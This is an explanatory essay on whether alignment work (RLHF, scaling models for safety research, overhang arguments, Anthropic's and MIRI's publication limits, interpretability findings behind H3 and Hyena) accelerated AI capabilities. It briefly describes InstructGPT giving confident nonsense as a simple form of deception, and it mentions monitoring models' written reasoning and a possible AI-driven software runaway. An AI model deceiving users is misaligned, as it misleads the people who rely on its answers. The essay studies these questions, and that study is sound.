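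$$\frac{10}{500}=2\%\qquad\text{to}\qquad\frac{10}{200}=5\%$$

Christiano had been thinking of a much narrower total, but said he was probably happy to accept the figure on this definition. He guessed that a lasting increase of 2 to 5 percent would bring AGI one to two weeks closer, and that an increase lasting one year would bring it less than a week closer. Overall, he estimated that the release of ChatGPT brought AGI one to four weeks closer.

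He gave no formula for turning percentages into weeks, but said the answer depended on how fast investment was already growing and on how quickly returns diminish, among other things. The importance of growth is easy to see in a simple model. Suppose AGI arrives once yearly investment reaches some fixed level, and investment multiplies by $G$ every year. A lasting increase by a fraction $f$ then brings AGI forward by

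$$\Delta t=\frac{\ln(1+f)}{\ln G}\ \text{years}$$

An extra 10 billion dollars matters less in a field that was about to grow quickly anyway. If investment triples every year, an increase of 2 to 5 percent saves 0.9 to 2.3 weeks, which is close to Christiano's guess. If investment grows by half every year, the same increase saves 2.5 to 6.3 weeks.

Habryka accepted the method but thought these dollars did more harm than average, because more of them would go directly towards AGI. He guessed a multiplier of 3 to 5, which raises Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks to 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks, because he also expected the extra investment to raise the total and allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race enormously. The 10 billion dollar figure doesn't include that chance, which explains part of the gap between the two men's estimates.

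| Assumption | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment due to ChatGPT | Probably accepts $10 billion on the broad definition | $10 billion |
| Effect of these dollars compared with average AI spending | No adjustment given | 3 to 5 times as large |
| Speed-up from the release | 1 to 4 weeks | About 8 to 16 weeks |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's impact | Small, since supervised training would have done about as well | At least half |

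The bottom row matters most for judging the research. By Habryka's figures, RLHF accounts for at least 4 to 8 weeks, while by Christiano's it accounts for almost nothing, even if ChatGPT itself accounts for a month. They disagree about how good a chatbot OpenAI could have made without RLHF, so a better estimate of total investment couldn't settle the question.

The total is doubtful too. One reader calculated that a company investing 50 billion dollars, with salaries of $300,000 and twice as much spent on equipment as on salaries, would employ about 55,000 people on AI. He guessed that the major companies together were investing about 50 billion. If the total is lower, 10 billion is a larger share of it, but it is also harder to believe that a single product led to that much investment.

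The calculation leaves out the effects of more companies entering the field, which Christiano and Habryka both thought might matter more than the weeks. Habryka considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the leading laboratories at the time, and harder to regulate. Another reader pointed out that large companies often welcome regulation that their smaller rivals can't afford.

It also treats all weeks as equal, which Christiano did not. If ChatGPT and everything after it happen a week earlier, the lost week comes from the quiet period before ChatGPT, when few people were doing anything about the risk. He therefore thought that bringing such a wake-up call forward by a week did no major harm. Soares would value the lost week more highly, because he thinks some alignment research has to be done one step after another, and the few people doing it in 2018 could have used that week.

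### Whether others would have done it anyway

Christiano was sure that somebody would have developed RLHF sooner or later. He thought Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, would have built the same thing or something equally good. Habryka found this example weak because he believed Schulman cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. Habryka wanted to see teams at other companies that had taken up the method with no connection to Christiano's circle. He knew of only one team elsewhere that had taken it up, at Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

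DeepMind's RLHF chatbot, Sparrow, isn't the missing example, because it came from a project led by Irving, who had started the language work at OpenAI. Ngo points out that the main candidates for the "someone else" who would have built ChatGPT were also nominally motivated by alignment, and they too justified their work by saying that someone else would do it. If all of them had declined, people with other motives would have had to develop the method. Nobody knows how long that would have taken, but there is little direct evidence for Christiano's picture of a crowded field in which others quickly fill any gap.

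Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, also objected in February 2023. It argued that people who believe unaligned AGI is a serious danger should not speed AI up merely because they expect others to do the same work soon, and should demand much stronger evidence first.

A reader of Christiano's post objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, developing it for the sake of alignment did neither harm nor good. Christiano replied that most scientific work has its effect by making things happen sooner and in a different way. By the reader's logic, he said, training larger language models would be harmless too, because someone would have done it eventually. A commenter under Ngo's post later called it "a kind of accounting fraud" to count only the good effects as counterfactual.

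This reply supports the claimed benefit, but it also revives the concern about harm. If Christiano's team brought RLHF forward by two years, alignment researchers gained two years with the method, and companies could have too. For the work to have been beneficial overall, the head start must have helped researchers more than companies. Christiano argued that his team did the work before it mattered commercially, and that others would have done it by the time it did. On this account, researchers got their head start in 2017, while companies had no use for the method until language models were good enough to sell, and by then they would have had it anyway.

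This argument is weakest on how much researchers gained from the head start. Christiano expected RLHF to lead quickly to debate and similar methods, but he acknowledged that most of this follow-up work didn't go well even with GPT-3. He had misjudged the size of model it needed by a factor of about 100. The argument against his work that he found most compelling was that he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that worked with smaller models. If the follow-up work had to wait for larger models, an early start on RLHF was worth less than he had hoped, and even a small harm could outweigh the benefit.

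### Ngo's reassessment

By 2026 the follow-up was overdue, and Ngo writes that, to a first approximation, it never came. The original plan had been to develop principled ways for people to check AI behaviour, but Anthropic increasingly replaced human judgement with AI judgement. Ngo also sees little in the RLHF papers that a far-sighted person trying to maximise capabilities would have done differently. Amplification was supposed to be safe because it built on imitation, yet every paper added reinforcement learning to improve performance.

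Ngo criticises alignment researchers' reasoning, but he doesn't claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world, and he gives Christiano some credit for writing a retrospective at all. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing advanced AI, defended the order in which Christiano had worked. He argued that if debate had appeared to succeed before anyone had studied RLHF, nobody could have told whether the debating had helped or the human ratings alone had produced the success. He agreed that several pieces of alignment research had made AI more profitable, but wanted the benefits counted as carefully as the harms.

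Another comment reported that Yudkowsky, a critic of capabilities research, had liked an early RLHF paper. A further reply identified the paper as the follow-up on summarising text, and explained that Yudkowsky was pleased because the researchers had measured how far they could push a model towards high scores before its real quality fell. Ngo said Yudkowsky's approval moved him somewhat from thinking that the work had predictably gone wrong towards thinking it had been "a reasonable bet at the time".

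### What a rule would have decided in 2017

In 2017 Christiano's team was teaching programs to play Atari games for alignment reasons, and many of its colleagues in the field thought the approach impractical. A ban on direct frontier work would have allowed the project. A careful case-by-case judgement would probably have allowed it too, because the likely harm looked close to zero and the main uncertainty was whether the method would work at all.

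Only a ban on any contribution to capabilities would have stopped reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is a new capability because it lets engineers train behaviour that they can't specify in code. But the same ban would have stopped nearly all experiments meant to make AI do what people want. If RLHF should have been stopped, the ban would have stopped it without anyone needing to foresee ChatGPT.

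The effect became easier to foresee later. Habryka says that for about two years before ChatGPT he had been arguing that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial use, and at least one person at OpenAI rejected the safety case for WebGPT while the project was under way. By then the researchers faced new decisions, such as whether to help turn the method into a product or build a chatbot with it. Deciding that the original experiments were acceptable did not settle those questions, and a researcher who had weighed the case only in 2017 would have been relying on an estimate several years out of date.

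The release of ChatGPT was another separate decision. Christiano thought critics should object to companies that deliberately generate hype rather than to safety research that makes products more viable. He pointed to Anthropic, which had trained a very similar assistant well before ChatGPT and kept using it for research without publicizing it, although it believed demonstrations would help it raise money. Ngo, who is otherwise critical of Anthropic, also credits it for holding back. A rule against releasing such systems would have allowed Christiano's experiments and delayed most of the investment that he and Habryka were arguing about, but only until another company released a chatbot.

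## Building stronger models in order to study their safety

RLHF works only on a model that can already make some sense of what people ask. In 2018 the best language models could hardly do this, and some of OpenAI's safety staff concluded that they needed stronger ones. They scaled the models up by training larger versions on more text with more computing power. Christiano could treat RLHF's effect on capabilities as incidental, but the people who built GPT-2 and GPT-3 intended to make models more capable, and safety was one of their reasons. Soares's request doesn't clearly address them, because they advanced the frontier on purpose but, by their own account, not for its own sake.

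### Scaling at OpenAI

GPT-1 was mainly the work of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever. Dario Amodei, who had started a safety team at OpenAI, pushed for larger successors because he wanted to move the work on human feedback from simulated robots to language, and GPT-1 was too weak for that. "We want a language model that humans can give feedback on and interact with," he told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019. He wanted it to be strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* (2025) quotes the passage at length from Hao's book *Empire of AI*.

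Irving remembered it much the same way. He told Sebastian Mallaby that his team had struggled to get language models to obey instructions, and then they thought, "OK, let's just make the language models stronger." Ngo quotes Mallaby's book, *The Infinity Machine*, in *What just happened?*.

Several of the people involved later founded Anthropic and repeated this explanation in *Building Anthropic*, a conversation the company published. One founder said that the models weren't smart enough for RLHF, and that this was "the whole reason for scaling these models up". He added that they still believed in this "intertwinement of safety and scaling". Many people at the time feared that a powerful AI might not understand human values or even be able to communicate with people. A model trained on human writing would at least have to learn much of what people leave unsaid.

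The founders also mentioned forecasting. They thought that if the safety team could predict the course of AI, others would take the team and its warnings more seriously. Its best-known result was the scaling laws, which describe how a language model's average error $L$ in predicting text falls as the computing power $C$ used in training grows:

$$L(C)\approx a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $a$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers fit to the results of small models. If $\alpha$ were 0.05, ten times as much computing power would cut the error by about 11 percent. Anyone with such a curve can estimate how well a very large model will predict text before paying to train it. A government could use the estimate to prepare, and a company could use it to justify the expense. Ngo thinks the paper did a lot to convince academic researchers that AGI was plausible. One commenter under his post said the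 paper stayed unpublished for about six months, and another had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. If he did, at least one of the people who made the forecast saw that publishing it might speed up the progress they predicted.

Hao's interview is the best evidence that the safety argument was more than a later excuse, because Amodei made the argument in 2019, before language models had made anyone much money. Ngo understands that Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China when he led the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips. Not all the safety staff agreed with scaling up models. Mallaby lists Christiano among those who favoured aggressive scaling, but Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2.

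### Irving at DeepMind

DeepMind turned to language later. Ngo, who joined in 2018, recalls that chief executive Demis Hassabis and other senior scientists had firm ideas about which algorithms would lead to AGI and paid little attention to GPT-1 or GPT-2. The few people there who thought seriously about AGI mostly expected it to need some kind of body, so they trained characters in virtual worlds.

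Mallaby credits Irving's arrival from OpenAI with tipping the balance. Irving knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He couldn't reveal this, but he told his new colleagues they had to raise their game. Hassabis doubted that a system could learn enough from language without experience of the physical world. Irving answered that language already contains the knowledge of people who have that experience. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he then led the work on Sparrow, the RLHF chatbot. Hassabis had thought RLHF too easy to work, but he said afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

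DeepMind would probably have turned to language models anyway once GPT-3 appeared in 2020, so Irving may have sped up the change by only months. But his move weakens the excuse that someone else would have done the work, since one of OpenAI's own researchers had to persuade DeepMind to compete.

Ngo remembers people at DeepMind making two safety arguments for language models: that good safety research needed larger models, and that language models were a safer route to AGI than the company's usual agents, which learn by trial and error. He finds the second argument hard to believe in hindsight. Language models turned out to be a crucial missing piece, so speeding them up was direct capabilities work, and people who feared reinforcement learning should have been reluctant to pioneer RLHF. Marks, the Anthropic researcher who defended Christiano, still thinks language models were the safer route.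 Today's models write out something close to their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor, and he thinks a different kind of AI might not have done so. Both could be right, since language models could be safer than the alternatives and still have arrived too soon.

Irving later left for AISI, the British government's AI institute. He wrote that technical safety work inside companies improves safety and also speeds up AI. He thought the arguments for this work were correct in many cases, but he found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

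### Anthropic's laboratory

Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), describes an AI assistant that the company's researchers trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. They complained that most alignment research dealt with narrow systems, tested one technique on part of the problem, or was speculative. They wrote that if researchers can address a problem directly, "one needs a good excuse for not doing so". They argued that the lack of capable, general AI systems had once been such an excuse, but no longer was now that large language models existed.

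Ngo objects that the researchers built a new kind of system so that they would have something to align, rather than making an existing assistant safer. That system became the predecessor of Claude, Anthropic's commercial model. He finds it absurd to call this tackling alignment directly. His objection is hardest to answer for helpfulness, since a model that does more of what users ask is both better aligned and more attractive to customers. Honesty and harmlessness overlap less with general ability, but the researchers couldn't study them in an assistant without first building one.

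A lab can also study a model without releasing it. Anthropic did this for a time with its assistant, so safety research was a better reason to build the assistant than to sell it.

### Alignment research before there were models to study

Until GPT-3, alignment researchers had nothing like a general AI system to study. They worked on theory, argued on forums and ran small experiments in reinforcement learning. Defenders of capabilities work consider the results poor. MIRI, which led the theoretical work, later said its efforts had failed. Stuart Russell's assistance games, a research programme from 2016, involve a machine that has to work out what a person wants. Critics also see little use for this approach in modern systems.

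Language models let researchers observe safety problems in real systems. *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position* gives the example of InstructGPT, which responded with confident nonsense to questions it had no information about. This was a simple form of deception, and capabilities researchers had their own reasons to fix it, since customers want true answers. The expectation in the post is that many small insights from cases like this will add up, rather than that one case will produce a breakthrough.

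A commenter replied that most capabilities research teaches very little about how AI works. He compared it to testing a new engine without any sensors inside, so that the engineer learns only whether it ran better or worse than expected. The post's author answered that nobody can put sensors in an engine before it exists. That justifies building some models, but not building a stronger one each year while the old ones remain poorly understood. Similarly, another reader wrote in 2022 that the argument had been better earlier, and that researchers could now do a lot without further advances.

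The weak record of the early years gives the defenders only limited support. Few people worked on alignment then, and they had little money, so the lack of models may not be the only reason they achieved so little. The record also only allows a comparison between having no general models and having GPT-3, which doesn't show how much safety researchers gain from the next model after GPT-3.

### The overhang argument

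Some alignment researchers go further and argue that faster progress now will make AI safer later. In outline:

1. AI capability depends on several inputs, including computing power, money, training methods and knowledge of what existing models can do.
2. If cautious people hold back one input, the others keep growing. Chips become cheaper, for example, even if nobody trains a larger model on them.
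3. The restraint will end at some point, because the rewards for breaking it keep growing.
4. Developers then combine the neglected input with everything that has built up, and capability jumps.
5. During such a jump, researchers and governments have little time to study one generation of AI before the next arrives.
6. Taking the easy gains now brings powerful AI closer, but it makes the last stretch slower, which is when extra time is worth most.

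Christiano wrote that low investment in language model agents creates "dry tinder", because companies will invest quickly once they see the profits. He also preferred that the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion. A company that already spends $10 billion has less room to multiply its spending quickly.

A simple calculation shows how the size of an overhang depends on the delay. From 2006 to 2021 the computing power that a dollar could buy doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, a pause of $T$ years in training larger models lets companies buy

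$$2^{T/2.5}$$

times as much computing power for the same money when it ends. The factor is 16 after ten years, about 3 after four years, and only 1.02 after four weeks. Overhangs are therefore a serious objection to a long pause that leaves chip production alone. They are a weak objection to one researcher declining a job, because a delay that small leaves almost nothing to catch up on.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile also depends on how useful early research is. A commenter under *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position* asked readers to choose between ten years before AGI, with the right kind of system available only for the last two, and six years with it available throughout. Suppose a year of research with such a system is worth $w$ years without one. The shorter period is better if

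$$6w>8+2w,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad w>2.$$

Someone who thinks early alignment research was nearly worthless will put $w$ far above 2 and choose the six years. Soares, who thinks the field is short of serial time, would put $w$ lower. Choosing the six years also assumes that faster capabilities research lengthens the time researchers have with the right kind of system. Another commenter wrote that if it only brings AGI closer, the effect is the same as putting every alignment researcher to sleep for several years.

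In a discussion of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, an alignment researcher at OpenAI described when closing an overhang is clearly good. It must be almost certain that someone will close it eventually. Closing it early must not attract more investment or give people extra time to find further improvements, and the overhang must not be the last obstacle to AGI. He later said his wording had been too strong, but he still thought the lost time usually outweighs the benefit.

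ChatGPT fails the second condition badly. It showed the public how much language models could already do, and billions of dollars in investment followed. A test of what a model can do comes much closer to meeting all three conditions if the researchers show the results only to a regulator.

### Compounding and the burden of proof

Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), which objected to Christiano's defence of RLHF, also argues that closing an overhang is the same as discovering a new capability sooner. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, knew the trick for a few years before it became widely known. Companies then started training models to reason this way. Conjecture believes the gap between discovery and publicity slowed progress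 drastically.

Conjecture also argued that progress compounds, so a small advance today can bring disaster much closer. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, replied that this doesn't follow from exponential growth. Under exponential growth, a given percentage gain, such as one from the extra investment that followed ChatGPT, saves the same amount of time whether it comes early or late, even though the gap in capability keeps widening. Shah wanted Conjecture to write down its equations and put in real numbers. One of the post's authors answered that the graph was only an illustration and that nobody has a detailed enough model of progress to do better.

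The OpenAI researcher suggested that Conjecture's claim might hold if growth were faster than exponential. Suppose capability $C$ grows in proportion to its own square, so that $dC/dt=kC^2$ for some constant $k$, and would pass every limit after $R$ years. Raising $C$ by a fraction $f$ now shortens that time by

$$\Delta t=R\,\frac{f}{1+f}$$

A 5 percent advance then shortens the time left by nearly six months if the limit is ten years away, but by only about one month if it is two years away. Growth of this kind is plausible if AI systems do more and more of the work of improving AI. Shah was right about the model Conjecture described, but Conjecture's warning about early advances may still be correct.

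Conjecture argued that when someone speeds up AI for the sake of alignment, the case for doing so "should be overwhelming", at least for people who put the chance of catastrophe from unaligned AGI above 10 percent. It compared this to how most people judge theft. They accept that stealing is sometimes justified, but they want very good evidence before they agree that a particular theft was. People can gain money and prestige by finding arguments for capabilities work, so a merely plausible argument should count for little. One group can also go ahead without asking the others, so the least worried group decides for all of them.

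Shah disputed the point about incentives. He had felt social pressure to *avoid* capabilities work at the alignment groups where he had worked, and knew of hardly any writing that urged alignment researchers to do it. But the other reason doesn't depend on incentives. If ten careful groups each estimate the effect of the same project, the group with the most optimistic error is the most likely to start it.

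Conjecture's standard allows exceptions in principle, but in practice it would stop nearly all work that aims to make models stronger, since nobody can produce overwhelming evidence about effects several years away. Amodei could not have met it for GPT-2. The standard is more useful for choosing between ways to do the same research, because a team that wants a stronger model to study may still have no good case for publishing its methods.

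### When every input speeds up

The overhang argument depends on some input staying scarce, so that taking the easy gains now leaves fewer for later. Ngo complains that its supporters never settled on which input that is. He says they defended faster progress in algorithms, then more investment, then greater public awareness, each time assuming that something else would hold AI back. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps" because the supposed limiting factor is always something that people concerned with safety have not yet decided to work on.

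Computing hardware was the best candidate. Ngo remembers Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce an overhang in computing power. Altman later planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the overhang, and Ngo concluded that the argument had never been his real motive. Hardware also proved less fixed than the argument assumed. AI investment accounted for 39 percent of the growth in real US output in the first nine months of 2025.

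The argument about hardware would fail almost completely if AI systems became good enough at AI research to keep improving the software that runs on existing chips, because progress would no longer have to wait for new factories. Ngo doesn't expect this, but he points out that several prominent safety researchers, including Christiano, now take it seriously. If they are right, he says, past efforts to reduce the hardware overhang only brought runaway progress closer.

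One commenter defended the argument by saying that its supporters had always accepted that AGI would come sooner, and had claimed only that each level of capability would last longer. He added that a software runaway would be slower if it started when fewer chips existed, because AI systems need chips to run and to test their ideas. Another commenter thought this was true in theory but that the timing had gone about as badly as possible, because the runaway was likely to coincide with the fastest growth in hardware spending. The first commenter had already conceded that impressive demonstrations can attract such spending and so weaken his case.

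That concession greatly weakens the overhang arguments, because starting early helps only if fewer chips exist at the critical moment, and the success of the early models is a large part of why companies are now building so many chips. Even Marks, who defends much of the alignment research that Ngo attacks, called the arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect". They are still a reason to worry about how a long pause would end.

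### Anthropic's limits on itself

Anthropic accepted the case for building strong models and at first limited what it did with them. In March 2022, when it had no public product, its founders called it a "focused research bet" on the Future of Life Institute podcast *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*. A year later, Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* said the company expected AI to have an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and wasn't confident that this would go well. Anthropic said it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up progress, and that it tried to be careful about demonstrating what its best models could do.

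This policy restricted publication and publicity. It didn't forbid Anthropic to train a model stronger than anyone else's, but some people thought the company had committed to more than the policy said. Ngo writes of Amodei's "intention for Anthropic not to advance capabilities", and complains that Amodei never discussed it publicly. If he had, Anthropic's employees and the wider field could have objected when the company began to push the frontier. As far as Ngo knows, no employee has publicly resigned over the change. Outsiders can't easily show that Anthropic broke a promise if nobody wrote it down.

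In September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first on its index of general ability.

A commenter under Ngo's post suspected that if Anthropic had released its assistant first, Claude would have become the household name and the company would have more influence over the public and politicians. He called Anthropic's early decision to hold it back one of the most consequential in the history of AI safety, and he wasn't sure it had been right. OpenAI released a chatbot anyway, so the main lasting effect may have been on which company led the market.

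Anthropic's researchers still withhold some results, though not always to slow AI down. Marks says he publishes less than he used to. Some of his work is too routine to write up, some would reveal how the company trains its models, and some makes models more valuable commercially. To publish that last kind, he would have to argue with colleagues who want to win the commercial race and with others who worry about speeding up competitors. Because both groups have reasons to oppose publication, outsiders can't tell from Anthropic's withholding of results how much it still cares about slowing progress.

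A more formal limit was its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts models into safety levels and requires stronger safeguards as they become more dangerous. In *Anthropic leadership conversation*, one of the company's leaders praised the policy for becoming clear enough that nearly all staff could read it and notice when something was going wrong. Unlike a ban on frontier work, the policy let Anthropic build the strongest model in the world as long as the safeguards kept up, and the company had pledged to pause if they didn't.

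Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped that pledge, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The condition has some logic, because when the leading company stops, progress at the frontier stops until someone catches up, whereas a company that is level with its rivals delays very little by stopping alone. But a company can meet the condition only by getting well ahead. And if several companies are level and all adopt the same rule, none has to pause, however dangerous their models have become.

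## Keeping results secret at MIRI and in interpretability

Researchers who fear that their work could speed up AI can also continue it but keep the results secret. Anthropic did this for a time with its chatbot. MIRI had gone further in 2018, when it began to withhold ideas.

### MIRI's policy

Soares (2018) announced in *2018 Update* that MIRI would make most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. This reversed the normal scientific practice of publishing unless there is a reason not to.

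The policy immediately covered a new line of research in which MIRI's staff wrote software to test their intuitions. They were looking for a more transparent alternative to gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks. MIRI still published some work. Its *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) lists new posts on decision theory and *Embedded Agency*, a series about agents that are part of the world they reason about.

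Soares explained the danger with two analogies. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so the user knows how large the error can be. It makes calculations safer but not faster, and if MIRI's discoveries were like this, it should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory can't classify pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to discovering the machine learning methods that can. If MIRI's discoveries were like that, publishing them might speed up AI, and Soares didn't think anyone could tell in advance which kind a given insight was. He accepted that the danger was smaller if AGI was close, because new theory would have little time to influence capabilities research. But MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

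He also thought secrecy would help his colleagues think. Many of them shied away from ideas whose implications for capabilities they hadn't yet checked. At MIRI's closed retreats, they reported thinking more freely and having wider-ranging discussions. Under the new policy, they could tell a colleague about an idea first and consider the danger before telling the public. The evidence for this benefit comes from the researchers' own reports, but the problem was real. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled that the institute had tried "paranoidly" to make sure its work on logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction is a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and it involved no practical engineering.

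Some of the reasons for secrecy were unrelated to danger. Writing up half-formed ideas takes time, and Soares doubted that outsiders gained much from MIRI's papers. He still expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks, because MIRI would find it harder to recruit, get outside criticism and show donors what they were paying for. A late release would also leave others less time to build on a result, and someone might waste effort rediscovering it.

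### Inside the bubble

Thomas Kwa worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, on a small team that Soares loosely mentored. He described the experience in a dialogue with two other LessWrong users, *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). The team formed a single "info bubble". Members could share their own ideas at their discretion, but they needed Soares's approval to share his ideas outside the bubble.

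This rule was hard to apply because the purpose of the project was to absorb Soares's way of thinking, so almost any idea the team had might have come partly from his. Before sharing an idea, they would have needed a long conversation about which other ideas it was based on. Kwa said this strongly discouraged them from sharing anything.

Soares also kept most of his detailed models from the team, because he thought they were close to capabilities insights. By Kwa's account, Soares thought a good team could manage without them, and that this team's chance of success was too low to justify the risk. Suppose that telling the team raises its chance of success by $\Delta p$, that success is worth $B$, and that telling it also creates a chance $q$ of a leak that does harm $H$. Soares should tell them if

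$$\Delta p\cdot B>q\cdot H$$

If the chance of a leak is 15 percent and the team's chance of success rises by 1 percentage point, success has to be worth more than 15 times the harm of a leak. If the chance of success rises by 10 points instead, the threshold falls to 1.5 times. Nobody can reliably tell a gain of 1 point from a gain of 10 in a project like this, so the calculation can support either decision.

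Kwa came to think that the team had been "overly cautious". The team feared that Soares's and Yudkowsky's way of thinking would spread through other alignment researchers to OpenAI and speed up capabilities there, but Kwa thought they had too little evidence for this. They eventually talked to an outside researcher, who pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner. Soares had predicted that secrecy would deprive the team of outside criticism, and Kwa spent extra months on the project as a result. Kwa also blamed the team's inexperience and Soares's unusual methods for its poor results, so more openness might not have saved the project.

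He suggested working in public until the results became impressive and only then going private. That would be safe if breakthroughs come gradually, as Kwa expected for his own team. But it wouldn't protect against the case Soares worried about most, in which a harmless-looking insight proves useful for capabilities years later.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute. Byrnes, commenting under *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, said he couldn't tell who was right because he didn't know the secrets. Another commenter there thought MIRI no longer led the conversation about AI safety, partly because it had published so little. In 2018 Soares had written that outreach was no longer where MIRI could contribute most, which made secrecy less of a drawback. A reader of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* praised the new focus on policy and outreach, which require the public's attention.

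### What an induction head does

When Soares asked people to stop advancing capabilities, he suggested that they try to understand how modern AI systems work. Interpretability researchers try to do this by studying what happens inside trained models. Mechanistic interpretability looks for the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation. The best-known claim that such research has sped up AI concerns one of these parts, called an induction head.

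Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer contains many attention heads, which compare the current token with earlier ones and copy information from those that match. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If "Mrs Dalloway" appears early in a text and the model later reaches "Mrs", the head finds what followed "Mrs" the first time and makes the model more likely to predict "Dalloway". Researchers at Anthropic argued in 2022 that induction heads account for most of a transformer's in-context learning, its ability to pick up a pattern from its input without further training.

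Attention compares every token with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length $L$. A text of 64,000 tokens takes about 1,000 times as much computation as one of 2,000. State space models avoid these comparisons by carrying forward a running summary of the text. Their computation grows roughly as $L\log L$, which is less than a 50-fold increase over the same range, but they were worse at language.

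In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) tried to find out why. They gave small models two artificial tests based on the work on in-context learning. In the induction-head test, a model has to recall the token that followed a special marker. In associative recall, it sees a list of key-value pairs and has to give the value for a certain key. The existing state space models did badly, so Fu and colleagues designed a new layer, H3, to pass both tests. They then trained larger models on ordinary web text and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between, so lower is better.

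| Model | Induction-head test | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not given |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | does not apply |

H3 computes

$$Q\odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K)\odot V\big)$$

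where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are three transformed copies of the input and $\odot$ multiplies them element by element. Suppose the model has seen the key "a" followed by the value 3. The shift component remembers the previous token, and the first multiplication lets 3 through only because that token was "a". The diagonal component then stores 3 for the rest of the text. When "a" comes up again, the second multiplication releases it.

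The work on induction heads therefore helped Fu and colleagues diagnose the problem and gave them a test to design for. But they describe their solution, H3, as "loosely inspired by linear attention", an older approximation of attention that needs less compute. Much of the speed came from a separate algorithm for running state space models on graphics chips, which was unrelated to interpretability.

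Their results also suggest that the diagnosis mattered less than it seems. H3 on its own clearly beat the older state space models. But when Fu and colleagues added two ordinary attention layers to both H3 and Gated State Spaces, Gated State Spaces came within 0.2 points of H3's perplexity, even though it had almost completely failed the induction-head test. The attention layers could presumably do the recall themselves. S4D also did better than Gated State Spaces on the tests but worse on perplexity.

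### From Hyena to current models

In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) removed attention completely. They used recall and induction tests "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" to identify three properties that make attention effective: the operation a layer performs depends on the text it is reading, any token can influence any later one, and the layer doesn't need more parameters for a longer text. They then built an operator with all three properties, which alternates long filters over the whole text with multiplications like those in H3. H3 is the special case with two such steps.

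At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20 percent less training computation. On texts of 64,000 tokens, it ran about 100 times as fast as highly optimised attention. Interpretability had a larger role here than in H3, because Poli and colleagues also cite the induction-heads research as evidence that attention uses only a small part of its compute-heavy capabilities for language, which was part of their reason for looking for a replacement.

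*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presented H3 in September 2023 as the first real example of a danger its author had thought mostly theoretical. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, replied that researchers had credited interpretability with advances before, but that as far as he knew, none of those advances had improved the best models or kept working at larger scale. He said most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks fail this way. He added that this was no reason to publish everything, because so few advances last that each case tells us little, and one that did last could have a very large effect.

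That December Albert Gu and Tri Dao, who had worked on both H3 and Hyena, published Mamba, a state space model that builds on the H3 layer. Companies including AI21 and NVIDIA have since released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention. So these architectures matter in some current models, mostly alongside the attention they were meant to replace. Their importance at the frontier is harder to judge, because the leading companies rarely publish their designs. It is also unclear how much the discovery of induction heads contributed, since people who wanted an alternative to attention that needed less compute would probably have noticed before long that theirs was bad at recalling earlier text.

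### The request for one example

A commenter under *Request* argued that alignment and capabilities research can't be separated cleanly. He wrote that good interpretability tools would work like the debugging tools graphics programmers rely on, and that engineers who could see their model's internal computations would improve it much faster than by trial and error. Another commenter asked him to name one substantial advance in the state of the art that transparency research had decisively influenced, and said that being able to imagine such an advance was not evidence. This second commenter saw "pretty much zero capabilities externalities" in the record, and thought researchers could measure such side effects.

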